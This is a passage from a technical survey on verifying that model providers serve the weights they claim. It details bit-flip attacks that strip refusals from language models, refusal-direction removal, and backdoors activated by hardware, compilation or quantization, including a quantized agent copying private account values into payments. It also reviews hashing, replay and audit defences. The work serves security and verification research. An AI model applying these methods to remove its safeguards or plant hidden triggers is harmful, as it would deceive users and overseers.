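Coalson and colleagues flipped bits to make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights in FP16. After 5 to 25 flips, the models complied with 80 to 98 percent of harmful test requests. In a separate test of three models, the unaltered versions complied with about 9 percent. Average accuracy on eight ordinary benchmarks fell by 2.3 percentage points.

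In Llama 2 7B, compliance rose from 1 percent to 63 percent after ten flips and 87 percent after 25, while accuracy fell from 52.2 to 50.3 percent. Larger models were no harder to change than smaller ones. Models with more extensive safety training usually needed 13 to 25 flips, compared with 5 to 20 for the Vicuna models, whose safety training was simpler.

About 95 percent of Coalson and colleagues' flips were in the two highest exponent bits. Flipping the second-highest exponent bit of an FP16 weight can multiply the weight by 256, turning 0.005 into 1.28. Such a change is easy to find by comparing individual weights with a trusted copy, but 25 such changes would shift an 8-billion-weight model by a relative L2 distance of only about 0.7 percent.

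### How much access the attacks need

A dishonest provider doesn't need these memory-fault techniques, because it controls the computer and can set any weight to any value. The experiments matter for this threat because they show how few bit changes are enough.

Outsiders face much higher barriers. The attacks by Li, Guo, Roy, Wang, Coalson and their colleagues all assume that the attacker can run a program on the same machine as the model and knows the model's weights, which is realistic for public models. Coalson and colleagues found that attackers don't always need the exact weights. Bit flips chosen on an earlier version of a model, before its final safety training, gave 70 percent compliance on the finished version. Flips chosen on less closely related models gave between 16 and 49 percent.

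Their most realistic test used a real Nvidia A6000 graphics card. They found only ten weak memory locations on it and used two of them repeatedly to make 19 to 25 bit flips in each of five models. Compliance with harmful requests reached 69 to 91 percent, and accuracy fell by 3.3 points on average. They assumed that the attacker shared the card with the model and that the operator had turned off error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits to repair flips.

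Other tests are less like a commercial service. Guo and colleagues flipped bits on a computer with 8 GB of main memory, half of what an 8-billion-weight model needs in BF16. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can pause the program running the model, but operating systems normally prevent one ordinary user from pausing another's programs.

ECC is a weaker defence against Rowhammer than it seemed in 2025. In July of that year, after researchers had demonstrated Rowhammer on graphics memory, The Hacker News (2025) reported advice to turn ECC on. Doing so could slow AI workloads on an A6000 by up to 10 percent. Newer cards such as the H100 were unaffected because their memory chips correct errors themselves. In August 2026, a security notice from OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for research, described a new attack called GPUThor, which causes several bit flips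 at once and overwhelms the system-level ECC that had stopped earlier attacks.

Johnivan (2025) wrote in *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable* that nobody had yet seen OneFlip used outside research. A verifier who finds a flipped bit cannot be sure that the provider flipped it, because another customer on the same machine may have done so or the memory may have failed.

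### Direct edits of language-model weights

Anyone who can write to the weights can also spread a change over billions of them. Coalson and colleagues compared their bit flips with a published method that estimates the direction in activation space that represents refusal and removes it from the model. This method changes between 0.7 billion and 23.4 billion weights, depending on the model. It weakened refusals about as well as the flips did and reduced accuracy by about two points less, probably because no single weight has to change much.

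Unlike a flipped exponent bit, which changes one weight a lot, a spread-out edit changes many weights slightly. Removing one direction out of 4,096 from a matrix with no special structure changes it by about 1/√4,096, or 1.6 percent, in relative L2 distance. That is ten times the effect of rounding to BF16, so a check on total distance would catch it. But a typical weight of 0.01 moves by only about 0.00016, or two to three BF16 steps, and a loose limit on individual weights might accept that. A verifier who has to allow for honest differences therefore needs to limit both the total distance and the largest single change. Limits at several percentiles, like those in TAO, do both. The stealth edits of Sutton and colleagues, which replace one neuron, fall between these two kinds of change.

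BadEdit and Concept-ROT plant backdoors by editing a model's weights. BadEdit's trigger is a chosen word or phrase, while Concept-ROT's is a whole subject. *Trusting What You Cannot See* exposed backdoors from these two published methods by replaying fine-tuning blocks, with computer science as the subject for Concept-ROT.

AFTUNE concludes from these tests, and from a search for the smallest harmful weight changes, that a verifier is unlikely to mistake honest rounding for tampering. The tests measure how visible the edits are, but not how well the backdoors work.

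The AFTUNE tests used relative L2 distance throughout, and the search for the smallest harmful change minimised that distance over all the weights. The tests therefore favour edits that spread a change across many weights. They do not show how a change concentrated in one exponent bit would compare with honest noise. The examples above suggest that this depends on whether the verifier measures the distance over a single matrix or over the whole model.

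### Hashing the weights in memory

A hash of the weights in memory exposes any change, however small. Wang and colleagues tested this defence by computing a hash just before the model starts answering requests and comparing it with one made in advance from a clean copy. If the two differ, the system does not run. The check took 2.4 milliseconds for the smallest model (262 kilobytes of weights) and 206 milliseconds for the largest (24 megabytes).

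Hashing runs at roughly 120 megabytes per second, so an 8-billion-weight model in BF16 would take more than two minutes. AFTUNE speeds this up by splitting the data into small pieces, hashing thousands of them in parallel on the GPU, and then hashing the list of results. Changing any piece, or the order of the pieces, still changes the final hash.

Where and when the verifier computes the hash matters as much as how fast it does so, because Rowhammer alters only the copy of the model in working memory. Roy and colleagues point out that reloading the model from disk restores the clean weights, so an auditor who reloads it before inspection finds nothing wrong. Hashing the file on disk also misses the change, because that file was never altered.

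Wang and colleagues run their check once, when the model is deployed. This catches their attack, which finishes before the first request, but a flip during service would go unnoticed until the next check. If checks ran hourly and the flip came at a random time, the altered model would stay in use for half an hour on average. A dishonest provider who knew the schedule could restore the correct weights just before each check, so the check times have to be unpredictable.

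A dishonest provider could also hash a clean copy of the model while answering requests with an altered one. AFTUNE's replay makes this harder to hide, because activations recorded from the altered copy will not match a replay with the hashed weights unless the difference falls within the tolerance.

### Limits on weights and repeated replay

Some defences check for implausible weights without using a hash. Coalson and colleagues tested one that, before each answer, resets any weight outside its layer's original range. Across three models, it cut compliance with harmful requests from 87 to 10 percent. But when the attacker chose only bit flips that kept weights inside the range, compliance rose to 70 percent. Limiting the size of activations had no effect, even against the ordinary attack.

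Range limits fail because a weight can change a lot and still be smaller than the largest weight in its layer. Comparing each weight with its original value avoids this problem, but it requires a trusted copy of the original weights, and a verifier with that copy can compare hashes instead.

Honest operators can also avoid storing weights in memory known to be vulnerable. When Roy and colleagues excluded every vulnerable page of memory on one chip, ResNet-20's accuracy returned to 91 percent and the trigger worked no better than on an undamaged model. The share of memory that was vulnerable, and so would have to be excluded, ranged from 7 to 61 percent across the three chips they tested.

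Replaying requests gives a verifier some evidence even without access to the provider's memory. An altered weight affects every request in which its input isn't zero, even if the answer stays the same. Suppose a weight changes from 0.75 to 1.5, its input is 1, and the layer produces 4,096 activations with a typical size of 1. One activation moves by 0.75, and the relative L2 distance for the layer is 0.75/64, or 1.2 percent.

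A verifier who replays in FP32 would easily notice the altered weight, because the honest differences Yao and colleagues measured between chips were typically 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. In BF16, a software update alone shifted Cankaya's activations by 1 to 5 percent, so a threshold wide enough to accept that update would also accept the altered weight. A limit on the largest single difference could still distinguish the update from the altered weight if the update's shift were spread evenly over the 4,096 activations, since each would then move by only about 0.01 to 0.05.

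## Experiments on models whose behaviour depends on rounding or precision

A matching hash shows that the provider holds the committed weights, but the same weights can give different answers with a different chip, compiler or number format. An attacker who prepares the weights can use this to build a model that behaves well in the setup used for testing but badly in the one used for deployment. The hash matches in both setups because the weights are the same.

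A verifier who replays such a model with the same setting as the provider gets the same bad answer and accepts it. With a different setting, the verifier gets a good answer and may accuse a provider who ran the committed weights correctly. In most experiments on this problem, the attacker could train or edit a model and publish it, but had no access to the machines that later ran it.

### Different answers on different chips

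Möller and colleagues altered image classifiers so that one chosen image got different labels on two types of GPU. They used ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a Vision Transformer on five Nvidia setups: an H100, an A100, an A100 split into virtual cards, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. For each pair of setups they made 100 attempts, each with a fresh copy of the model and a new random image.

In FP32, the attack worked at least 94 percent of the time, averaged over each GPU's pairings, with one exception. The whole and the split A100 gave bit-identical results on ResNet-18, so there was no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8 percent of their original performance. In FP16 and BF16, the attack worked more than 99 percent of the time, with the same exception.

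In AFTUNE, by contrast, FP32 left a clear gap between honest noise and any deviation that changed an answer. The results differ because AFTUNE's attackers had to find a large enough deviation in an ordinary model, whereas Möller and colleagues edited the weights until the chosen image was almost tied between two labels. An attacker who can edit the weights can make the logit margin as small as the honest noise in FP32.

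For the Vision Transformer, creating the near-tie alone made two GPUs disagree in 56 percent of attempts. Further small edits that changed the rounding errors raised this to 96 percent. To find where the disagreement arose, the researchers ran an image through the first few layers on one GPU and the remaining layers on another. Most of the difference came from the first layer in the Vision Transformer, but it built up gradually over many layers in the other two models. Some pairs of GPUs computed the Vision Transformer's first layer identically, yet the attack worked just as well on them, so making one layer reproducible would not stop it.

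The attack's success rate fell as the number of chosen images grew. It stayed above 50 percent for up to four images, but the attack failed on larger sets. Attempts to produce a wrong label on exactly one type of GPU and the right label on all the others succeeded 64 to 99 percent of the time. The attack would suit someone who wants to change the outcome for a particular photograph or application, but not someone who wants to sabotage a whole service.

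A tolerance check on activations would accept both runs, because they differ only by ordinary rounding. A provider that can choose which GPU handles the request could therefore choose between the two labels, and even a bit-for-bit replay on the same type of GPU would reproduce the label it chose. The rule that Yao and colleagues propose for near-ties should help, because both labels have almost the same logit on every chip.

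Möller and colleagues also tested defences that an operator could apply without knowing about the backdoor. The table gives the share of backdoors that still worked.

| Defence | Vision Transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the FP32 model partly in 16 bits | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |
| One step of fine-tuning on ordinary images | 6.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Three steps of fine-tuning | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0% |

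Changing the batch size was an unreliable defence. Depending on the model and the GPUs, the backdoors' success rate stayed near 100 percent, dropped to about 50 or 20 percent, or fell to almost zero. Random noise in the image had little effect up to about 1,000 of the smallest steps in the number format, but the success rate fell quickly as the noise increased beyond that. In FP32, 1,000 steps is about one part in ten thousand, less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so a defender may need to add very little noise.

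Möller and colleagues recommend fine-tuning. It changes the weights, so the model's owner would have to do it before publishing the hash.

### Backdoors that appear after compilation

A compiler translates a model into faster code for a particular chip, often by merging operations. It might replace (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 with 0.1x + 0.2, which is the same in exact arithmetic but can round differently. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared three image classifiers before and after compilation with three standard compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. The outputs always differed, by 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, but no label changed on 100 test images.

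They then built backdoored versions of six classifiers, triggered by a small patch in the corner of the image. Before compilation, models shown the patch chose the attacker's label about as often as random guessing would, and four published backdoor detectors gave the models scores similar to those of clean models. After compilation, the patch produced the attacker's label in 97 to 100 percent of cases. On ordinary images, each model's predictions before and after compilation agreed at least 99.9 percent of the time.

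This backdoor works on any image that carries the patch, so it is far more useful to an attacker than one tied to a single image. Some units near the start of the network stay at zero in the original model but become slightly positive in the compiled one when the patch is present. Later layers amplify that signal into a different answer. Zamir's proof about layer-by-layer checks uses the same principle. Chen and colleagues show that an attacker can train this behaviour into realistic classifiers and trigger it with ordinary rounding. They got similar results with the text classifiers BERT and RoBERTa.

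The backdoored classifiers were up to three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, which a buyer would notice only with a clean version for comparison. Testing under the wrong compiler would not reveal the backdoor. In one experiment, a trigger aimed at PyTorch's compiler on a GPU worked 99.8 percent of the time there, but only at the level of chance under the other five combinations of compiler and processor. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoors but did not remove them. On three models, the success rate fell from about 100 percent to 24, 18 and 5 percent, compared with 10, 10 and 1 percent by chance.

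Chen and colleagues also looked for similar behaviour in models nobody had tampered with. They took the 100 most downloaded image models on Hugging Face and searched for images on which the top two logits nearly tied and compilation flipped the label. They then replaced as many pixels as they could with random values while keeping the flip rate at 80 percent or higher. In 31 of the 100 models, the remaining pixels acted as a natural trigger.

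These triggers came from a deliberate search and covered large parts of the image, so ordinary users are unlikely to encounter them. But a dishonest provider could run the same search on a public model and then decide for each request whether to use the compiled version.

### Certified networks that fail in use

Some programs try to prove that a network gives the same label to every input within a small distance of a given input. They usually model the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results.

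Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this gap matters even for networks trained in good faith. They adjusted the brightness of test images until a certification program could only just prove that the label was safe, then searched for tiny changes that flipped the label in real software. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five ways of computing the network's convolutions, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The least accurate method, which is also faster, produced 32 of the successes. They warn that certifying a slightly larger distance than necessary does not guarantee protection, and recommend that the makers of these programs state which implementations their proofs cover.

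Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the numerical setting they run in. FP32 cannot store 2²⁴ + 1, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, whereas a 64-bit format gives the correct answer, 1. They put a calculation of this kind in a network that reads handwritten digits and made its answers depend on the result. The network was 98.11 percent accurate in one format and 0.11 percent in the other.

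Three more networks behaved differently depending on the order of additions. Szász and colleagues ran them in eight settings, combining two software packages, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. The first network misbehaved in five settings. In PyTorch on a GPU, it got almost every digit wrong when it processed one image at a time and almost every digit right with batches of ten. The second misbehaved in one setting. The third misbehaved in none, because very few orders of addition triggered it.

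They then ran eight certification programs on 100 images per network. They ran one of these, β-CROWN, in 32-bit and 64-bit versions on a CPU and a 64-bit version on a GPU. All the programs found the first of the backdoors that depend on order, and four found the second, which the researchers attributed to luck. None found the third, or the backdoor that depends on precision. Missing the precision backdoor is the more serious failure, because it was active in ordinary FP32 arithmetic, while none of the eight settings activated the third order-based one.

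The researchers also prove why this happens. When a program tracks upper and lower bounds through a sum, the bounds contain the deployed result if the program adds the numbers in the same order as the deployed software, but adding them in another order can give a result outside the bounds. The researchers suspect that the worst order is too hard to compute in general. A reliable certificate would therefore have to assume a deterministic machine and follow its exact order, precision and rounding, and they do not offer a program that does this.

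As a different remedy, Jia and Rinard suggest rounding weights and activations to steps so coarse that differences between implementations disappear. Ordinary quantization does not provide this protection, and it gives attackers another trigger.

### Backdoors that quantization activates

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values, so different full-precision models can have the same quantized copy. If the allowed values are 0.01 apart, for example, every weight between 0.095 and 0.105 becomes 0.10. An attacker can search the models that round to the same harmful copy for one that behaves well at full precision.

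Researchers had planted such backdoors in image classifiers by 2021. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to language models, showing that widely used quantization methods can turn an apparently harmless model into a harmful one on the user's own computer.

In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor in two models that translate from English to Ukrainian. The backdoor swapped words for "friend" and "enemy" in military messages. In FP16, neither model swapped any of these words. After 8-bit quantization, NLLB-200 swapped 56 percent of them and M2M100 swapped 83 percent. In NF4, a 4-bit format, the figures were 82 and 85 percent.

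At full precision, the attack lowered translation quality scores by 5 to 6 points out of 100, which a strict acceptance test could detect. Dardini and colleagues also acknowledge that the regular wording of their synthetic messages may have made the swap easier to teach than it would be with real ones.

*AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) studied agents, which are language models that take actions by calling other software. A chatbot's harmful answer usually causes harm only if a person acts on it, but software can carry out an agent's call without anyone reading it first. Liu and Yan tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights on three kinds of planted behaviour: calling an unnecessary tool, copying a marker from the user's request into a call, and recommending a particular travel company.

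None of the models showed the behaviour at full precision on inputs containing the trigger. After quantization they showed it in 76 to 100 percent of cases, and in more than 90 percent for 12 of the 18 combinations of model and task. These rates are for the most effective of three formats in each combination, so a given customer's format might give a lower rate. The most effective format varied between combinations, so a tester could not have picked one in advance as the worst case.

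Liu and Yan also served a 9-billion-weight model from two addresses, using the same file for both. The FP16 service behaved normally, while the NF4 service carried out the planted action on every test request. In a simulated banking task, a quantized agent copied a private account value into an outgoing payment in all 20 attempts for each secret, while the full-precision version never did so in 100 attempts.

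### The choice of quantization method

An attacker who publishes a model does not know how each customer will quantize it. To see how much this matters, Dardini and colleagues aimed their translation backdoor at 8-bit quantization and then ran the models in three 4-bit formats, which space the allowed values differently. The table gives the share of friend and enemy words that the models swapped.

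| Model | 8-bit (the attack's target) | NF4 | INT4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 84% | 46% | 5% | 5% |
| M2M100 | 86% | 5% | 6% | 6% |

The number of bits alone does not predict whether the backdoor survives. M2M100's figure for NF4 is low, but the backdoor may have disappeared along with much of the model's ability to translate. Its translations of neutral text in that format scored 9 out of 100 for quality, against 35 for NLLB-200. A modified version of the attack raised NLLB-200's figure for NF4 from 46 to 72 percent, so customers cannot count on an unusual format to protect them.

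Liu and Yan found an even sharper contrast between two popular methods that use calibration data. Their backdoor worked 87 percent of the time under AWQ, which rounds each weight separately, and never under GPTQ, which adjusts later weights to make up for the rounding of earlier ones. The attack hides the harmful behaviour by moving weights within their rounding intervals, and under GPTQ even those small moves change how other weights round. An earlier version of the model that still misbehaved at full precision also misbehaved under GPTQ, so GPTQ did not remove the harmful behaviour. An attacker who designed the weight changes for GPTQ might therefore succeed.

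*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes a compromised quantization tool that adds a backdoor while it compresses the model. The paper points out that the original file stays unchanged, so a hash of that file would not reveal the backdoor. A hash of the quantized file could expose the tampering if the verifier repeated the compression with a clean tool and the same calibration data.

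### A baseline at the same precision

A verifier with a trusted copy of the model can check the provider's output against it. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* (2026) tried this with Token-DiFR, which compares the provider's tokens with those the trusted copy generates from the same random seed. The tests covered three small models, two 4-bit formats and three kinds of planted behaviour: refusing harmless requests, inserting chosen content and writing insecure code.

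When outputs were checked against a full-precision reference, Token-DiFR flagged the harmful models but also flagged honest 4-bit copies of the clean ones. Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR to catch providers who quantize without saying so, and flagging the clean copies is correct for that purpose. But if the customer agreed to a 4-bit service, a flag no longer distinguishes a harmful model from a harmless one.

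The remedy was to compare each 4-bit service with a 4-bit baseline. Both sides then contain the same kind of rounding error, and any remaining difference comes from the underlying weights. With this change, the test raised no false alarms on clean models and still flagged every harmful model tested.

The matched baseline removes the difference between full precision and 4 bits from the comparison, so the threshold can stay tight. A looser threshold would have had to accept that whole difference, and a harmful model could have gone undetected within it.

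The method needs a clean original model. If the attacker also supplied the reference model, its 4-bit copy would contain the same backdoor and the comparison would not detect it. The tests covered only planted behaviours that quantization alone triggers. A backdoor that needs a particular phrase as well as quantization might leave a smaller trace in ordinary answers. Finally, the verifier must know which format the provider uses. A provider that lied about the format could again look dishonest for the wrong reason, or look honest when it is not.

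### Comparing settings

A verifier without a clean original can still compare the suspect model's behaviour at different precisions. Liu and Yan found that inspecting the file did not help, because statistics of the weights, such as how many are close to a rounding boundary, matched those of the clean model to three or four digits. They recommend running the same file at full precision and in every quantized format customers might use, and treating any difference in behaviour as a warning.

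Two proposed repairs rely on the difference between a full-precision model and its quantized copy. *ReQOR* (2026) uses the full-precision model as a reference for correcting the quantized one. The defender needs a small set of harmless examples but does not have to know whether there is a backdoor or what it does. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) tries to correct the shift that quantization causes in the weights. Its tests include attackers who know about the defence and plant extreme values in each layer to make that shift harder to correct. Both methods assume that the model behaves well at full precision, so neither protects against a backdoor that is also active at full precision.

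The number of tests a verifier needs depends on whether the backdoor has a trigger. The lowest swap rate in Dardini and colleagues' main experiment was 56 percent. If each test message contained one relevant word and the swaps were independent, a tester who sent five messages would miss the backdoor less than 2 percent of the time. But the tester would have to think to include messages about friends and enemies.

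Random tests are much less useful against a specific trigger. Liu and Yan's agents never called the planted tool without the trigger, and Chen and colleagues' compiled classifiers agreed with the originals on almost every ordinary image. To find the hardware backdoors, a tester would have to try the exact image the attacker chose. Liu and Yan therefore suggest combining the comparison with a search for triggers.

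A verifier could also look for triggers in real requests, because an attacker has to send a trigger to use the backdoor. A verifier who already replays a sample of requests could run each one a second time in a reference setting, such as FP32 without a compiler. The sample would still have to include a triggered request, so the limits on catching rare outputs apply here too. Honest models word their answers differently at different precisions, so for agents it would be better to compare the tools they call and the details they pass on than the text they write. A mismatch would suggest a problem with the model, but it would not show that the provider had cheated.

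Dardini and colleagues conclude that whoever approves a model must test it in the final configuration that customers will use. This is the most direct check, but the configuration has to match closely, since one of the certified networks behaved differently when the batch size changed from one image to ten. A commitment that covers only the weights does not hold the provider to the tested configuration. The commitment would also need to specify the chip, compiler version, number format, quantization method and batch size, and a routine software update would mean testing the model again.

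## Observations of commercial model services

Providers of commercial model services usually don't commit to a chip, compiler or number format that an outside auditor could check against. The auditor can only send prompts and compare the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Several groups have tried this on commercial services, and the developers Moonshot AI and Anthropic have described what went wrong when their own models ran badly.

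### A test for whether two sets of answers match

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the audit as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy, several times each at temperature 1. Every pair of answers to the same prompt then gets a score for the number of positions at which the two texts agree. The distance between the two sets is

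(average agreement within the reference set) + (average agreement within the service's set) − 2 × (average agreement between the sets).

If both sides run the same model in the same way, the three averages are equal apart from chance and the distance is close to zero. Suppose that reference answers agree with each other at 10 positions out of 50, the service's answers agree with each other at 20, and pairs drawn from both sets agree at 10. The distance is 10 + 20 − 2 × 10 = 10, because the service's answers are less varied. The auditor draws both sets from the reference copy many times to find out how large a distance chance can produce.

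Gao and colleagues first tried the test on altered copies of five models. They made these copies by storing the weights in 4, 8 or 16 bits, or by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text. With 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers per prompt and a false positive rate of 5 percent, the test had a median power (the share of altered copies it detects) of 77.4 percent. Its power was much lower against the 16-bit copies.

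That figure comes from comparing tokens, but commercial services often return only text, so the auditor has to compare characters, which is harder. For Llama 3.1 8B, the character version always detected a 4-bit copy or a model from another family. It detected the larger Llama 3.1 70B in 75 percent of cases, the watermark in 32 percent, and an 8-bit copy in 7 percent, barely above the false positive rate.

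### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues ran the character version of their test on 31 endpoints, each a single model at a single provider. The endpoints belonged to nine companies, and each served one of four Llama models. The researchers accepted both FP32 and FP16 as honest. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both references, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, in at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven endpoints failed, while chance should produce fewer than one failure among the 31.

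Perplexity failed the audit on all four models, Amazon Bedrock on three, Groq on two, and Fireworks and Replicate on one each. Azure, DeepInfra, Together and Anyscale passed on every model tested. Each audit cost a dollar or less.

Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from the reference about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo differs from Llama 3 8B, but that doesn't mean Perplexity had substituted another model. In the examples that Gao and colleagues print, three Perplexity answers to one prompt all name the same publisher and year, while the reference answers vary. Sampling at a lower temperature than requested would have that effect.

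Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any practice that changes a model's answers. Fireworks mentioned reusing stored answers for similar requests, and Together mentioned quantization. But Together passed every test, so either the quantized versions were not running on these endpoints or the test couldn't detect them. The second explanation is quite plausible, given the 7 percent figure for 8-bit weights. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and states that the company saw no results before publication.

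### One-word answers from 165 models

*One Token Is Enough*, by Tomáš Bruckner, reports a much broader and shallower audit from July 2026. Language models asked to choose at random tend to favour certain answers, which differ from model to model. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. He gave ten such tasks, including naming a colour, a city or the result of a coin flip, in four languages to 165 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. He usually repeated each task 30 times. The 326,047 answers cost about $34.

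The distance between two models' answers runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for no overlap.

| Pair compared | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the same model's answers | 0.140 |
| The same model at two providers | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

The test had an equal error rate of 7.3 percent, measured at the threshold where it rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors. But each genuine case compared two halves of one model's answers, collected over the same period and from the same mix of providers. An auditor will usually compare one provider with another, and when Bruckner did that, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The error rate in a real audit is therefore probably higher than 7.3 percent.

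The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but its distance from an open-weight Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights was 0.141, almost exactly the distance between two halves of the same model's answers. Palmyra X5 could be that Qwen model, or a version with light further training that did not change these habits. Heavy further training can erase them. An Nvidia model known to derive from Llama was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Bruckner did not contact the companies before publishing, so the paper contains no reply from Writer. If Palmyra X5 is based on the Qwen model, as it appears to be, the issue is branding, since Writer had not promised to serve some other published set of weights.

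Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, and found that ten differed by more than the 5th percentile of distances between different models. Bruckner describes these ten pairs as differing more than two distinct models typically do, which is too strong, because 95 percent of pairs of different models are further apart than that threshold. GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI were 0.392 apart, below the median for different models. The widest gap, 0.716, was between Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of Llama 3.2 3B, which must have differed in some substantial way.

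### Replaying five Llama services

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues queried five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, where no shared seed is needed. They collected about 500,000 tokens from each provider and scored them against their own BF16 copy of the model. For comparison, they also scored local copies with 8-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and 4-bit weights.

Groq's score fell between those of the BF16 copy and the copy with the 8-bit cache, consistent with the near-BF16 service it advertised. SiliconFlow advertised 8-bit weights and scored like the 8-bit copy. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra all scored higher. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template (the fixed layout for formatting a conversation as model input) with an older hidden instruction. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains much of the gap for those two, but they did not separate its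 effect from other causes. They do not explain Hyperbolic's score.

A year earlier, DeepInfra had passed all of Gao and colleagues' tests of the same model, and Groq had failed one. The methods differ and the services may have changed in between, so the two audits don't contradict each other. A verdict on a provider therefore goes out of date, and it depends on which settings the auditor treats as correct.

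### Kimi K2 at different vendors

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many companies sell access to them. Moonshot's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports that Kimi K2's performance was inconsistent across these vendors and that customers had no easy way to check. Its test focuses on tool calls. Karvonen and colleagues cite results in which some vendors reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity to the reference on coarse statistics of tool-call behaviour.

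Kimi's later post, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, discusses the causes. Users had reported odd benchmark scores, and Moonshot traced a significant portion of them to wrong decoding settings, such as the temperature. It fixed those settings in its own service, but then found a stark difference between its service and a third-party one on another benchmark. After testing more providers, it concluded that such differences were widespread. The post attributes them to engineering deviations in general and does not accuse any vendor of deliberately cutting costs.

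Part of the trouble came from the files supplied with the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's near-perfect tool calling on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Its main advice is to use copies of Kimi K2 with chat templates from after a particular correction. A vendor who had downloaded the weights earlier and run them faithfully could therefore have scored badly.

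Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it has an interest in showing that its own service is the best. Its public test suite is nevertheless fairly demanding. The suite first checks that a vendor enforces the right settings, then runs benchmarks that include long mathematics answers, because cache bugs and damage from quantization may not show up in short ones. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

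### Faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's case is more informative about causes, because the company could inspect its own servers. Between August and early September 2025, three faults degraded the answers of its Claude models. InfoQ (2025) summarises the company's explanation:

- A routing error related to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.
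- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips caused errors while the model was generating tokens. It affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.
- A latent compiler bug disrupted the step that shortlists the most likely tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Karvonen and colleagues describe the symptoms as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts and obvious syntax errors in code. They note that the service sometimes could not choose the most likely token, and that this went unnoticed for weeks. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the root causes by 12 September and added Opus 3 to the affected models that same day.

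The TPU and compiler faults affected token selection, not the weights, so a hash of the weights would not have revealed either fault. A seeded token check should have caught both quickly, but only Anthropic, or an auditor it gives access to, has the weights needed to run one on Claude.

Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes the company's denial that it ever reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The company's explanation is detailed enough to be credible, but nobody outside can confirm it, so customers who suspected the company of deliberately lowering quality to cut costs could not settle the question.

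A second episode shows how little the model itself has to change. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about its coding tool to three changes in the product around the model:

| Change | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, but users found the tool less intelligent |
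| Bug in clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | The model lost its earlier reasoning on every turn |
| Hidden instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | One test showed a 3 percent drop |

Anthropic states that its developer API was unaffected. The first change deliberately reduced quality to increase speed, and the company announced it to users inside the product. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the complaints at first, and finding the bug took more than a week even with full access to the code. All of these answers would have passed a replay of the recorded inputs with the correct weights.

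### Audits from the second half of 2026

Recent audits mostly try to cope with this variety of honest settings. In *API-TAIL*, researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies used providers' descriptions and a short probe to sort 36 endpoints for two open models and choose services for testing false alarms. They excluded ten that used 4-bit weights, added hidden instructions or ignored the requested temperature. Even the model developer's own service applied an undocumented penalty to words that had already appeared, and an audit that did not allow for such penalties would have failed it. The remaining 26 endpoints count as honest because nothing suggested otherwise, but nobody inspected their servers.

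Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tests relays, which are resellers that pass requests on to other companies. The method needs only text from the relay and from a trusted service, and it uses 250 requests per audit. It detected most substitutions among 16 models, but it could also reject a relay that had only changed the settings of the right model. *AgentProv* (2026) attributes this partly to differences in providers' hidden instructions, and compares models by the tools they call rather than by their prose. It distinguished all 630 pairs of models tested. The researchers in both studies knew which model was which, so the results measure how well the methods work and provide little evidence of how often real services substitute models.

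*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites measurements that found silent downgrades, switched models and billing discrepancies at gateways, which sell access to several companies' models through one address. According to the paper, such replacements may come from misconfiguration, cost control or misrepresentation.

### Reading a failed or passed audit

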